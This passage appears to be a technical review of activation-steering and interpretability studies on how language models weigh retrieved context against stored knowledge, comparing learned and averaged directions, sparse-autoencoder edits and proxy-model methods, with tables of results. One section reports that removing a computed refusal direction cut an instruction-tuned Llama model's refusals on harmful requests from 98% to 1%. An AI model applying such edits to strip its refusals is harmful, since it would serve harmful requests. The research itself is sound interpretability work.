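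This MLP converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found no dimension of the residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. For the residual-stream column of the table, they therefore had to define "disconnected" as the part that has no effect on three attention heads known to use the position information. The residual stream is also a bottleneck, because everything that earlier layers have computed at a token position passes through it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions there and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

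### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such patches reveal facts about how a network represents information, and that the proposed check can also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, the output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1) of the hidden values. The part of the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) along this combination is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest does not affect the output. When Wu and colleagues patched x = 1 from x = 5 using only (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the check.

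The value of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but a direct calculation gives an output of 5, with no loss. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when rescaled, because both patches then exchange everything that affects the output. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6 and so scores better than the genuine direction. Wu and colleagues' broader point therefore holds, because the check cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since a different choice of coordinates would swap the roles.

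The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the patch in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a component is important if it removes nearly half of the preference for the correct name, because three such components together would change the answer. But a percentage of the preference can exaggerate a small change. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which removes about half of the preference without changing the answer.

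Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained on one pair may do no more than produce that pair's answer. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction needs to be trained on many examples and tested on examples outside the training set.

There is little disagreement about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the learned direction changed 70% of the answers as intended in the residual stream, compared with 4% in the MLP.

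### How far the evidence answers the objection

The context-sensitivity direction meets the conditions both groups agree on. It lies in the residual stream, Minder and colleagues trained it on many items, and it changes most answers on new items. This is the best reason to think it is not an illusion of the kind found in the MLP, and the other three types of evidence are weaker than they seem.

Setting the value to a constant offers no protection. In the two-coordinate case, setting the value along (1, 1)/√2 to c changes b from 0 to

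b = c/√2 − a/2.

With c = 6, b becomes 3.7 or 4.7, depending on a, and with c = −6 it becomes −3.7 or −4.7. The experimenter could choose the output through a coordinate that the model never uses. The edit pushes b further from its normal value than exchanging values between prompts, which only moved it to 1.

Transfer shows that the response to u existed before fine-tuning, but a dormant pathway could also have existed then. Fine-tuning only added small matrices to the attention blocks, so the original model should have nearly all the same pathways, used and unused. Transfer to the base model is a stricter test because instruction tuning changes more of the weights, but base and instruction-tuned models still have much in common.

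It is also unclear why steering beat the verbal instruction in the untouched model. The instruction may set the value along u too weakly, or the edit may activate a pathway that the model does not use for this choice. The correlation favours the first explanation, because the value varies less in weaker models, but it cannot exclude the second. In the two-coordinate case, the value along (1, 1)/√2 is 0.7 for one intent and −0.7 for the other, so an illusory direction also has a gap between the intents. Wu and colleagues note more generally that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on the output.

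The Llama experiments don't compare the learned direction with the parts of the model that read the information, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2. They calculated which direction in the residual stream had the most influence on the attention of the three heads that use the name's position. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude. In Llama, layer 24 is the candidate for reading the intent. An experimenter could calculate which direction after layer 16 most affects what layer 24 retrieves, and measure its similarity to u. A high similarity would be good evidence that the model uses the direction itself.

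### Other directions shared by base and tuned models

For comparison, a direction for a different behaviour, truthfulness, has been tested in the same model family, Llama-3.1 8B. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed this direction as the difference in means between true and false statements, and used it to switch the model's verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They scored the effect from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. In the instruction-tuned model, across six sets of statements, the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. The two models' directions also had a high cosine similarity.

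The refusal direction behaved differently. Du and colleagues computed it as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the activations to prevent refusals or added it to cause them. The table gives the share of the instruction-tuned model's responses that began with a refusal.

| Requests and edit | No edit | Its own direction | Direction from the base model |
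|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect here, and its cosine similarity with the instruction-tuned model's direction is very low. But Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model did control the base model. Transfer from a tuned model to a base model can therefore succeed even when the base model's direction for the same behaviour is quite different. Minder and colleagues tested transfer only from a fine-tuned model to a base model. Their result shows that the base model responds to u, but not that starting with the base model would have led to the same direction.

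Other information can transfer more easily in the opposite direction, from the base model to the tuned one. When Du and colleagues patched activations on factual statements between the two models, those from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. Given this result, it is notable that u works in the base model at all.

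Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained only on example conversations, without the later stages of instruction tuning. Adding the base model's refusal direction raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 85%. Removing the same direction left its refusal rate on harmful requests at 99%. The direction was therefore sufficient to cause refusals in this model but not necessary for them. Setting the value along u tests only whether u is sufficient to change a model's behavior.

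Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished instruction-tuned model could make its responses express the trait more strongly, and directions from later checkpoints had a larger effect. Tuning reduced some of the effects. For the evil and sycophantic traits, this happened mainly during the stage that trains the model to prefer some responses over others. A base model and its tuned version can therefore share a direction but respond to it with different strength.

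Activation scale varied widely between checkpoints, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the size of each edit as a fraction of the steered model's average activation length. Applying the same rule to the fine-tuned Llama base model would be a simple test of whether the values −6 and 6 were the problem.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions from the end of pretraining. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the vectors are still about 73 degrees apart, so effective steering does not require a close match. If later layers respond to a direction w, moving an activation a distance k along another direction u changes its value along w by k(w·u), where w and u are unit vectors. With a cosine similarity of 0.3, an edit along u must be about 3.3 times as large as an edit along w to have the same effect along w, and it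 also has side effects in other directions.

Behaviour alone may not identify one direction as the correct one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a non-identifiability result for steering vectors, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). Non-identifiability means that the available observations fit more than one answer equally well. So although u works in several versions of Llama, each version may have a somewhat different direction of its own.

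*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measures such differences with vectors that improve a model's performance in mathematics. Like u, these vectors are trained rather than computed from averages. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version produced 28% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors produced. The figures for two other model families were 38% and 36%. Most transfers gave some benefit, but the vectors worked much better in the model they were trained for.

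Minder and colleagues compared the steered base model with the same model following instructions. This is an easier standard than a direction learned in the base model, because a transferred direction could work better than instructions and still achieve only part of what the base model's own direction would. Learning a direction in the base model, with the ten examples in the prompt, would provide the missing comparison. Its cosine similarity with u would show whether the two models share a direction. Setting the base-model direction in the instruction-tuned model would also test transfer from base to instruction-tuned, which failed for refusal.

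## Directions computed from averages, and how they compare

Minder and colleagues learned the context-sensitivity direction by gradient descent, which required pairs of opposite instructions and a model fine-tuned on the task. Computing a difference in means requires only two sets of prompts and a subtraction. Lou and colleagues computed their knowledge-selection direction this way, and it outscored the learned direction in all 16 comparisons they made. But a difference in means reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, and in this case only one set contains a passage.

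### From paired prompts to a steering vector

Lou and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B. They wrote two prompts for each question. The clean prompt contains only the question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The conflict prompt contains the same question after a passage with a false answer, such as a statement that the capital is Lyon. Neither prompt includes an instruction about which source to use.

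The direction was computed only from questions that the model answered correctly on the clean prompt and on four paraphrases, but answered with the false claim on the conflict prompt. On these questions, the model therefore knew the fact but followed the passage. The test questions cannot have been restricted to cases where the model followed the passage, because the unsteered Llama model gave the passage's answer to only about half of them.

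Let q̄ be the average activation at the last token of the clean prompts, and c̄ the average at the last token of the conflict prompts, both at the same layer. Lou and colleagues chose the layer with the largest angle between q̄ and c̄, excluding the final layer, where activations mostly reflect the next word. This gave layer 10 in Llama, 16 in Gemma and Mistral, and 21 in Qwen. The learned direction is at a later layer in Llama (16) and Gemma (27). Because the angle does not directly measure steering, they also tested the edit at each layer separately, and found that layers with a larger angle generally gave better control.

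The direction is the difference between the two averages,

v = q̄ − c̄,

and steering adds a multiple of it at one token of the conflict prompt:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive steering coefficient α favours stored knowledge and a negative one favours the context. As written, the formula does not rescale v to unit length, so α counts in multiples of the gap between the two averages. With α = 1, the average conflict activation becomes c̄ + (q̄ − c̄) = q̄, the average for a question with no passage. With α = −1, it becomes 2c̄ − q̄, which is the same distance from c̄ in the opposite direction. The coefficients are therefore not comparable with the values of −6 and 6 in the earlier experiment.

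One test item asks who designed the Earth Day flag, and its passage names Andreas Vesalius. Without steering, Llama answers "Andreas Vesalius". As α grows, the answer first mentions both Vesalius and John McConnell, the true designer, and then only McConnell. Other answers change less. When asked who sang "White Wedding", with a passage that credits Dido, the model begins to mention Billy Idol, the actual singer, at α = 0.4 but still names both singers at α = 2. When asked which continent the George V Coast is on, it repeats the passage's "Africa" even at α = 3, although the coast is in Antarctica.

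### Results on NQ-Swap and MacNoise

Lou and colleagues tested the direction on NQ-Swap and on MacNoise, another set of questions whose retrieved passages contain a substituted answer. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain only the answer from the desired source. "Learned" refers to the context-sensitivity direction and "averaged" to the knowledge-selection direction.

| Data and model | Stored: no steering | Learned | Averaged | Context: no steering | Learned | Averaged |
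|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| NQ-Swap, Qwen | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| NQ-Swap, Mistral | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |
| MacNoise, Llama | 46.1 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 27.3 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| MacNoise, Qwen | 50.8 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 35.1 |
| MacNoise, Gemma | 45.5 | 59.4 | 76.9 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 40.6 |
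| MacNoise, Mistral | 50.3 | 56.8 | 61.6 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 31.1 |

The direction moves every rate the right way, but rarely far enough to count as a switch between context and stored knowledge. On NQ-Swap, Llama gains 23 points toward stored knowledge but only 6 toward the context, and at most 55.5% of the questions could have been answered correctly under both settings. Qwen gains 8 points toward stored knowledge and 19 toward the context, so the method's effect toward the context is not always weak.

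On Llama, the averaged direction leads the learned one by two to three points. Small changes to where the edit takes place have larger effects. Editing at a different token near the end of the prompt raised Llama's stored answers on NQ-Swap from 56.8% to 65.6% and lowered its context answers by only 1.5 points. Editing between the attention block and the MLP, instead of after both, raised Mistral's context answers from 60.2% to 71.1% without lowering its stored answers. A lead of a few points could easily come from such choices. They are less likely to explain the averaged direction's 22-point lead in stored answers on Gemma, although the learned direction may have been less well tuned there too.

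The control directions from random splits of the prompts, applied with the same coefficient, left the average rate within 1.5 points of the unsteered rate in all 16 cases. Lou and colleagues do not explain how they made the splits. If each half mixed clean and conflict prompts, the two halves' averages would be nearly equal. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the difference along v would typically be about 2% of v's length, so multiplying it by the same α would give a very small push. The vectors did have some effect, because Llama's rate of stored answers varied with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over ten splits. Still, this is a weaker control than a random direction of the same length as v.

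Two further tests show how the effect depends on the prompt. When Lou and colleagues gave Llama eight times as much contextual evidence, its unsteered rate of stored answers fell from 33.7% to 17.1%, but steering still raised it to 47.9%. They also applied the edits to questions with no conflicting passage, all of which the unsteered model had answered correctly. Steering toward stored knowledge reduced accuracy to between 81% and 98% across four datasets. An edit that only selected stored knowledge should not have reduced accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because these activations were already near q̄, and the edit pushed them well past it.

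### Conflict, or just a passage?

A direction computed from clean and conflict prompts could mainly indicate whether the prompt contains a passage. Steering toward stored knowledge would then work by making the model process the prompt as if the passage were missing. Such steering could be useful, but it would not show that the model has an internal variable for choosing between context and stored knowledge.

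Minder and colleagues found that attention layers 12 to 16 in Llama bring the intent to the last token. An edit at layer 10 comes before this, so it seems more likely to change what those layers respond to than to overwrite a choice the model has already made. This is uncertain because the layer numbers are approximate and the two experiments used different prompts.

Lou and colleagues addressed the problem with two control directions. Both start from the same question-only prompts, but one compares them with aligned passages, which support the true answer, and the other with irrelevant passages taken from another question. The three directions are similar:

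| Passages in the two contrasts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Conflicting and aligned | 0.899 |
| Conflicting and irrelevant | 0.879 |
| Aligned and irrelevant | 0.875 |

A cosine of 0.899 means that about 81% of the squared length of the conflict direction lies along the aligned direction (0.899² ≈ 0.81). An aligned passage creates no conflict, so most of the conflict direction must come from something else, probably the presence of a passage. The part at right angles to the aligned direction is not negligible, though, at √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 times the length of the whole vector. Some of it may be sampling noise, which Lou and colleagues could have estimated by computing the same direction twice from separate halves of the data.

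They then steered with all three directions on four datasets. ParaConflict contains false claims, each supported by a paragraph, CounterFact contains short false statements, and MemoTrap contains instructions to end a familiar phrase unexpectedly. The figures are again percentages of answers from the desired source, apparently for Llama.

| Desired source and data | No steering | Conflicting | Aligned | Irrelevant |
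|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, ParaConflict | 15.9 | 86.5 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Stored, MacNoise | 46.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Stored, MemoTrap | 67.1 | 84.1 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Stored, CounterFact | 36.0 | 54.4 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| Context, ParaConflict | 81.7 | 96.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Context, MacNoise | 27.4 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| Context, MemoTrap | 29.7 | 57.0 | 49.9 | 47.5 |
| Context, CounterFact | 60.8 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

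The columns are best compared only with one another, because some of these rates are higher than the paper reports elsewhere for the same kind of steering. For stored answers on MacNoise, for example, the rate is 73.5% here but 60.0% in another table.

Lou and colleagues conclude that the conflict direction captures more than general sensitivity to context. It produces the largest gain in every row of the table, but the controls come closer to it when steering toward stored knowledge than toward the context. Toward stored knowledge, they achieve more than half of its gain in six of eight cases. On ParaConflict, even the direction from irrelevant passages produces a gain of 58 points, compared with 71 for the conflict direction. Toward the context, the controls achieve more than half of the gain only on MemoTrap, and on CounterFact they make the model follow the context less often than it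 does without steering.

This pattern makes sense if v has two parts, a trace that any passage leaves and a component specific to conflicts. Subtracting the trace pushes the model back toward the answer it would give without a passage. Adding the trace to a prompt that already contains a passage does little, so steering toward the context has to rely on the conflict-specific component. On this reading, much of the effect toward stored knowledge does not need that component.

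The difference could also come from the size of the edits. Lou and colleagues do not say whether they tuned the coefficient separately for each control, and a shorter vector with the same coefficient would make a smaller edit. A more direct test would subtract the average for conflicting passages from the average for aligned ones, so that both sets of prompts contain a passage. They list this direction in an appendix but report no results for it. It would have a different confound, because the aligned passages are true and the conflicting ones are false.

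### Separating the passage from the instruction

Better evidence comes from a method that resembles Lou and colleagues' with the sign reversed. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) took activations on a prompt containing an instruction to rely on the context, a passage and a question, then subtracted activations on the question alone. They averaged the difference over 1,501 NQ-Swap examples, using 20 wordings of the instruction so that no single phrase would dominate. In Llama-3.1 8B, they added twice this vector at layer 13, which they chose by trying every layer on 200 held-out questions. They applied this edit to every token the model generated, not just to the end of the prompt.

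Write s for the instruction, c for the passage and q for the question. The vector splits exactly into two parts:

h(s, c, q) − h(q) = [h(s, c, q) − h(c, q)] + [h(c, q) − h(q)].

The first bracket is the effect of the instruction, with the passage present on both sides. The second is the effect of the passage. Anand and colleagues steered with each part separately on NQ-Swap:

| Vector | Answers from the context | Answers from stored knowledge |
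|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 22.8% |
| Instruction part | 64.0% | 18.1% |
| Passage part | 67.0% | 11.4% |
| Both | 75.4% | 8.0% |

The passage part has the larger effect, so the concern about Lou and colleagues' direction is justified. But the instruction part also works, which the presence of a passage cannot explain. Separately, the two parts increase context answers by 8.5 and 11.5 points, and together they increase them by 19.9, almost exactly the sum. Anand and colleagues take this as a reason to contrast the instruction and the passage jointly. It could equally mean that adding two helpful parts works better than adding one. They did not test whether either part alone would match the combined effect with a larger multiplier.

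Another direction comes from multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in each pair contain the same passage, question and two options, one from the context and one from stored knowledge. They differ only in the final letter, A or B, and each letter stands for the context answer half the time. This makes the pairs the best-controlled contrast of the group. The direction raised context answers from 55.5% to 69.5%, about 70% of the full vector's gain.

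On a subset of the ConFiQA benchmark, doubling the steering multiplier from 2 to 4 cut context answers from 70.8% to 24.3%, and more than half of the outputs became visibly repetitive. Rewording the prompt can work about as well as steering. When Anand and colleagues presented the passage as something "Bob" had said and asked for Bob's opinion, context answers on ConFiQA's single-step questions rose from 35.3% to 70.4%. Steering alone raised them to 70.9%, and combining the two raised them to 77.5%.

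*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes another way to remove unrelated differences, for conflicts in code generation. It takes the average difference between conflicting and ordinary prompts and projects it onto the weight vector of a probe, a linear classifier that detects conflicts. The result is always a multiple of the probe's vector, so the averages determine only its length and sign. The results varied with the task and the desired source, as might be expected, since detecting a conflict is a different problem from deciding which source to follow.

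### Editing many features or none

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, avoided the confound by using only prompts with a conflicting passage. They sorted these prompts into two sets by whether the model's answer followed the passage or its stored knowledge. The sets can still differ in other ways. For instance, the model probably knows the facts better in the set where it used stored knowledge.

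Their method, SpARE, does not subtract the average activations directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ.

Each fᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and most of the values zᵢ are zero for any given prompt. Zhao and colleagues select the features whose values carry the most information about which source the model will follow. To steer toward stored knowledge, they subtract context features and add stored-knowledge features, up to their usual values. Suppose a context feature has a value of 3 and averages 5 when the model follows the context. The edit subtracts only 3, which brings the value to zero. If a stored-knowledge feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, the edit adds 3. The edit differs from prompt to prompt, whereas v is always the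 same.

SpARE changes four layers of Llama-3 8B (13 to 16) and six of Gemma-2 9B. In Gemma, it selects fewer than 0.05% of the roughly 131,000 features in each layer's dictionary, or at most about 65 per layer. Zhao and colleagues chose to edit features because each one is meant to represent a single concept. Ordinary activations mix many concepts, so editing activations directly can disturb unrelated information.

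An even smaller set of features can work at least as well. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried the selected features one at a time in two late layers of Gemma. Most had little effect, but a few single features changed more answers than the whole set. They then looked for features that many other features activate, and kept those in the most effective layer and the layers before it. In Gemma this left eight features, which together worked better than any one alone. Across models and datasets, accuracy was on average 18% higher than with the best method that edits large sets. The experiments steered only toward the context, so it was not tested whether eight features would be enough to steer toward stored knowledge.

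A different question is which layers to edit. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, trained a small autoencoder on each layer of Llama-3 8B and scored the layer by how well the resulting codes separate the two behaviours. They then applied SpARE's vectors at the best layers, which were 5 and 11 to 16. The change from SpARE's own layers made little difference:

| Llama-3 8B | NQ-Swap, stored | NQ-Swap, context | MacNoise, stored | MacNoise, context |
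|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6% | 42.7% | 19.0% | 69.4% |
| SpARE | 47.5% | 77.7% | 30.7% | 92.2% |
| REAL | 49.3% | 80.2% | 32.6% | 92.8% |

CSKS, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, leaves the activations alone. They fine-tuned two small models, one to follow the context and one to follow stored knowledge. At every step, they add the difference between the small models' token scores to those of a large model:

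new scores = large model's scores + α × (context model's scores − stored-knowledge model's scores).

The coefficient α works much like a steering coefficient. In Llama-3 70B, positive values raised a difficulty-weighted score for following the context from 38.1 to 66.7 out of 100 on one dataset, and α = −2 lowered it by 15.9 points. The method also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although Wang and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens. Its disadvantage is that it requires running two extra models.

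CSKS uses a single number, α, to smoothly adjust how much a large model relies on context or stored knowledge, without using any fixed direction inside that model. The difference that α multiplies changes with every prompt and token, so smooth control by one coefficient is not evidence that a model represents the choice between context and stored knowledge in one dimension.

| Method | What it changes | Where in Llama | Dimensions |
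|---|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitivity direction | Value along a trained direction | Layer 16 | One |
| Knowledge-selection direction | Adds a difference in means | Layer 10 | One |
| ContextFocus | Adds a difference in means | Layer 13 | One |
| SpARE | Adds and removes selected features | Layers 13–16 | Often dozens per layer |
| REAL | Makes SpARE's edit at other layers | Layers 5 and 11–16 | Often dozens per layer |
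| CSKS | Token scores | After the last layer | No fixed direction |

Lou and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same questions. On NQ-Swap with Llama, SpARE reached 58.7% for stored answers and 52.7% for context answers, compared with 56.8% and 55.5% for their single direction. SpARE's editing of dozens of features thus had no clear advantage over using one direction. Lou and colleagues mark the 55.5% in bold as the best result, but CSKS (57.2%) and ContextFocus (56.8%) both scored higher.

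Their figures for other methods can be much lower than those first reported. On NQ-Swap, ContextFocus moved answers 7 points toward the context in their test and 20 points in Anand and colleagues' own. The two tests use different prompts and scoring rules, and Anand and colleagues already instruct the model in the prompt to answer according to the context, so rankings from a single comparison are not very reliable.

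Lou and colleagues also misattribute some of the methods in their results table. They credit JuICE, which edits attention heads, to Jin and colleagues, but it comes from Li and colleagues. They credit PH3 to Li and colleagues, but it appears to be the head-removal method of Jin and colleagues. They credit CK-PLUG to Zhao and colleagues, but it comes from *Parameters vs. Context*, by Bi and colleagues. CK-PLUG detects conflicts from changes in the uncertainty of the model's token probabilities.

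### The unmeasured angle to the learned direction

The learned and averaged directions serve the same purpose in the same model, but no one seems to have published the angle between them, so it is unclear whether they are the same direction. Lou and colleagues' appendix on "Context-Sensitivity Direction Similarity" covers only their own three contrasts. The learned direction comes from layer 16 of Llama and the averaged one from layer 10, so a fair comparison would require computing the average at layer 16 or learning a direction at layer 10.

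Even then, the angle between two vectors might not show how similarly they work, because vectors that point in quite different directions can act through nearly the same parts of a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three vectors for refusal at the same layer, one computed from averages and two learned by training. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues then traced which connections between later components carry each vector's effect. The sets overlapped by about 90% or more when they compared a smaller set with a larger one, and the connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others.

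A more informative test for the choice between context and stored knowledge would combine the two edits. An experimenter could add the averaged direction v at layer 10 and measure the value along the learned direction u at layer 16. If v works through u, this value should move toward the stored-knowledge side, and resetting it to its original level should cancel most of the effect on the answer. If the answer still changed after the reset, v would have to be acting by another route.

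## Tests on datasets and tasks not used to find the direction

Minder and colleagues learned the context-sensitivity direction from one-word questions about encyclopedia facts. Lou and colleagues computed the knowledge-selection direction from short questions whose passages contain a substituted answer. If either direction encodes a general choice between context and stored knowledge, it should also work on prompts unlike these. Both groups tested this, mainly on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

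### Multi-hop questions and arithmetic

Minder and colleagues tested their direction on two harder kinds of question. One kind, multi-hop questions, requires an extra step of reasoning. In one example, the context states that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question asks which country Tunis is in. The answer is France according to the context and Tunisia according to stored knowledge.

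In the arithmetic questions, the context redefines part of an expression. The ordinary value of (5 + 1)/2 is 3, but if the context states that 5 = 9, the value becomes (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The model can't simply look up either answer, so the direction has to control which of the two calculations it performs.

On both tasks, steering alone did about as well as a verbal instruction alone, or better. This held for the fine-tuned Llama model, the original instruction-tuned model and the base model with ten examples. Results were similar for Gemma and Mistral, each steered along its own direction.

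The verbal instruction is a weaker baseline on these tasks than on the original one, though. The fine-tuned Llama model followed instructions slightly less well on multi-hop questions than on encyclopedia facts, and much less well on arithmetic. Mistral's scores fell sharply on both. Steering could therefore match the instruction and still fail on many questions.

The arithmetic questions illustrate why models follow the context better when they can copy the answer. If the context gives (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model only has to copy the 7. If it gives 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to work out that 8/2 = 4. Fine-tuned models have the same weakness when following instructions, so the cause is probably difficulty in reasoning from a false premise rather than a fault in the direction. The wrong answers could help confirm this. If a model steered toward the context answers 3, it has used its stored knowledge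 instead, but if it answers neither 3 nor 4, it has probably miscalculated.

### New wordings, relations and datasets

Lou and colleagues made smaller changes to the task but tested more of them. They first varied the wording of the false claims. ParaConflict states each claim in two forms, a single sentence such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of football" and a paragraph that describes his fame in football. For each category of fact, they computed a direction from the single sentences and applied it to the paragraphs. It shifted Llama's answers toward the desired source, and it did the same in most categories in the other three models. The direction is more robust to this change than attention heads, since the same change reversed the effect of two of the four heads in Li and colleagues' experiment.

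They then changed the type of fact, using six relations from CounterFact: citizenship, manufacturer, occupation, religion, sport and original broadcaster. They computed a direction from each relation and tested it on the other five. Steering worked across all six, so the direction is not specific to one type of fact. However, a direction that mainly represents whether a passage is present would transfer in the same way.

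The broadest test applied the NQ-Swap direction to other datasets without recomputing it. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from the desired source before and after steering.

| Desired source and data | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, MacNoise | 46.2 → 60.0 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 51.0 → 61.6 |
| Stored, ParaConflict | 15.8 → 83.9 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 3.4 → 21.4 |
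| Stored, CounterFact | 35.7 → 38.9 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 32.4 → 45.5 |
| Context, MacNoise | 27.0 → 34.1 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 23.8 → 45.0 |
| Context, ParaConflict | 81.4 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 92.9 → 94.7 |
| Context, CounterFact | 60.0 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 65.2 → 71.9 |

All 24 rates rise, as do the eight for MemoTrap, whose prompts contain an instruction instead of a false claim. The gains range from less than 1 percentage point to 68. Gemma has the best result, on ParaConflict, where 92.8% of its answers come from the desired source in each direction. If both figures are shares of all the questions, Gemma must have used the desired source in both directions on at least 92.8 + 92.8 − 100 = 85.6% of them. That is as good as the 83% pair accuracy that Minder and colleagues reached on their own task.

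Llama's results on CounterFact are the weakest, with gains of 3 points toward stored knowledge and less than 1 toward the context. Gemma gains more than 25 points each way on the same data, so the dataset's format cannot fully explain Llama's results. In the experiment that compared conflicting, aligned and irrelevant passages, steering raised the rate of stored answers on CounterFact by 18 points, and that experiment apparently also used Llama. Part of the explanation may therefore be that a coefficient that suits NQ-Swap is too small for CounterFact. If so, the direction would still transfer, but a developer would have to tune the coefficient for each new kind of prompt.

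### Retrieved documents and long conversations

Lou and colleagues also applied the NQ-Swap direction to tasks closer to real use, this time only to make the models rely more on the prompt. RGB has 100 questions, each with up to three retrieved passages that support a false answer, and a model gets credit for giving that answer. CRAG pairs factual questions with web search results, which may be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

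The other three tasks concern past conversations. LoCoMo and LongMemEval contain questions about details from earlier sessions. LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a reply takes account of something the user said before. For example, when a user who once suffered identity theft mentions shredding receipts, a good reply connects this to the theft.

| Task | Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
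| RGB | 100 | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 500 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 500 | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 401 | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 500 | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |

These figures come from the main results table. An appendix also lists the gains for Llama, but several do not match the scores printed beside them. For LoCoMo-Plus, it lists a gain of 5.0, but the scores rise from 32.7 to 36.7, a gain of 4.0.

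The large gains are on RGB for Llama and Gemma, and on LoCoMo-Plus for Qwen. RGB is the task most like NQ-Swap, because its passages directly contradict the model's stored knowledge. Most of the other gains are below 5 points, and none on CRAG or LongMemEval exceeds 2.5.

Gains this small could be noise. Llama's gain of 2.1 points on CRAG amounts to about ten questions out of 500. If steering changed whether the answer was correct on 10% of the questions, and was equally likely to help or hurt each time, the score would typically move by about √50/500, or 1.4 points, by chance. A control direction computed from a random split of the prompts raised the same score by 1.0 point. The twelve gains on CRAG, LoCoMo and LongMemEval are all positive, which makes pure chance less likely, but the results are not independent because the four models answered the same questions.

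Lou and colleagues write that they fixed the coefficients on NQ-Swap, but also that they evaluated all coefficients on each task's test questions. If they picked each task's best coefficient after seeing the test scores, even a useless direction would tend to show small gains.

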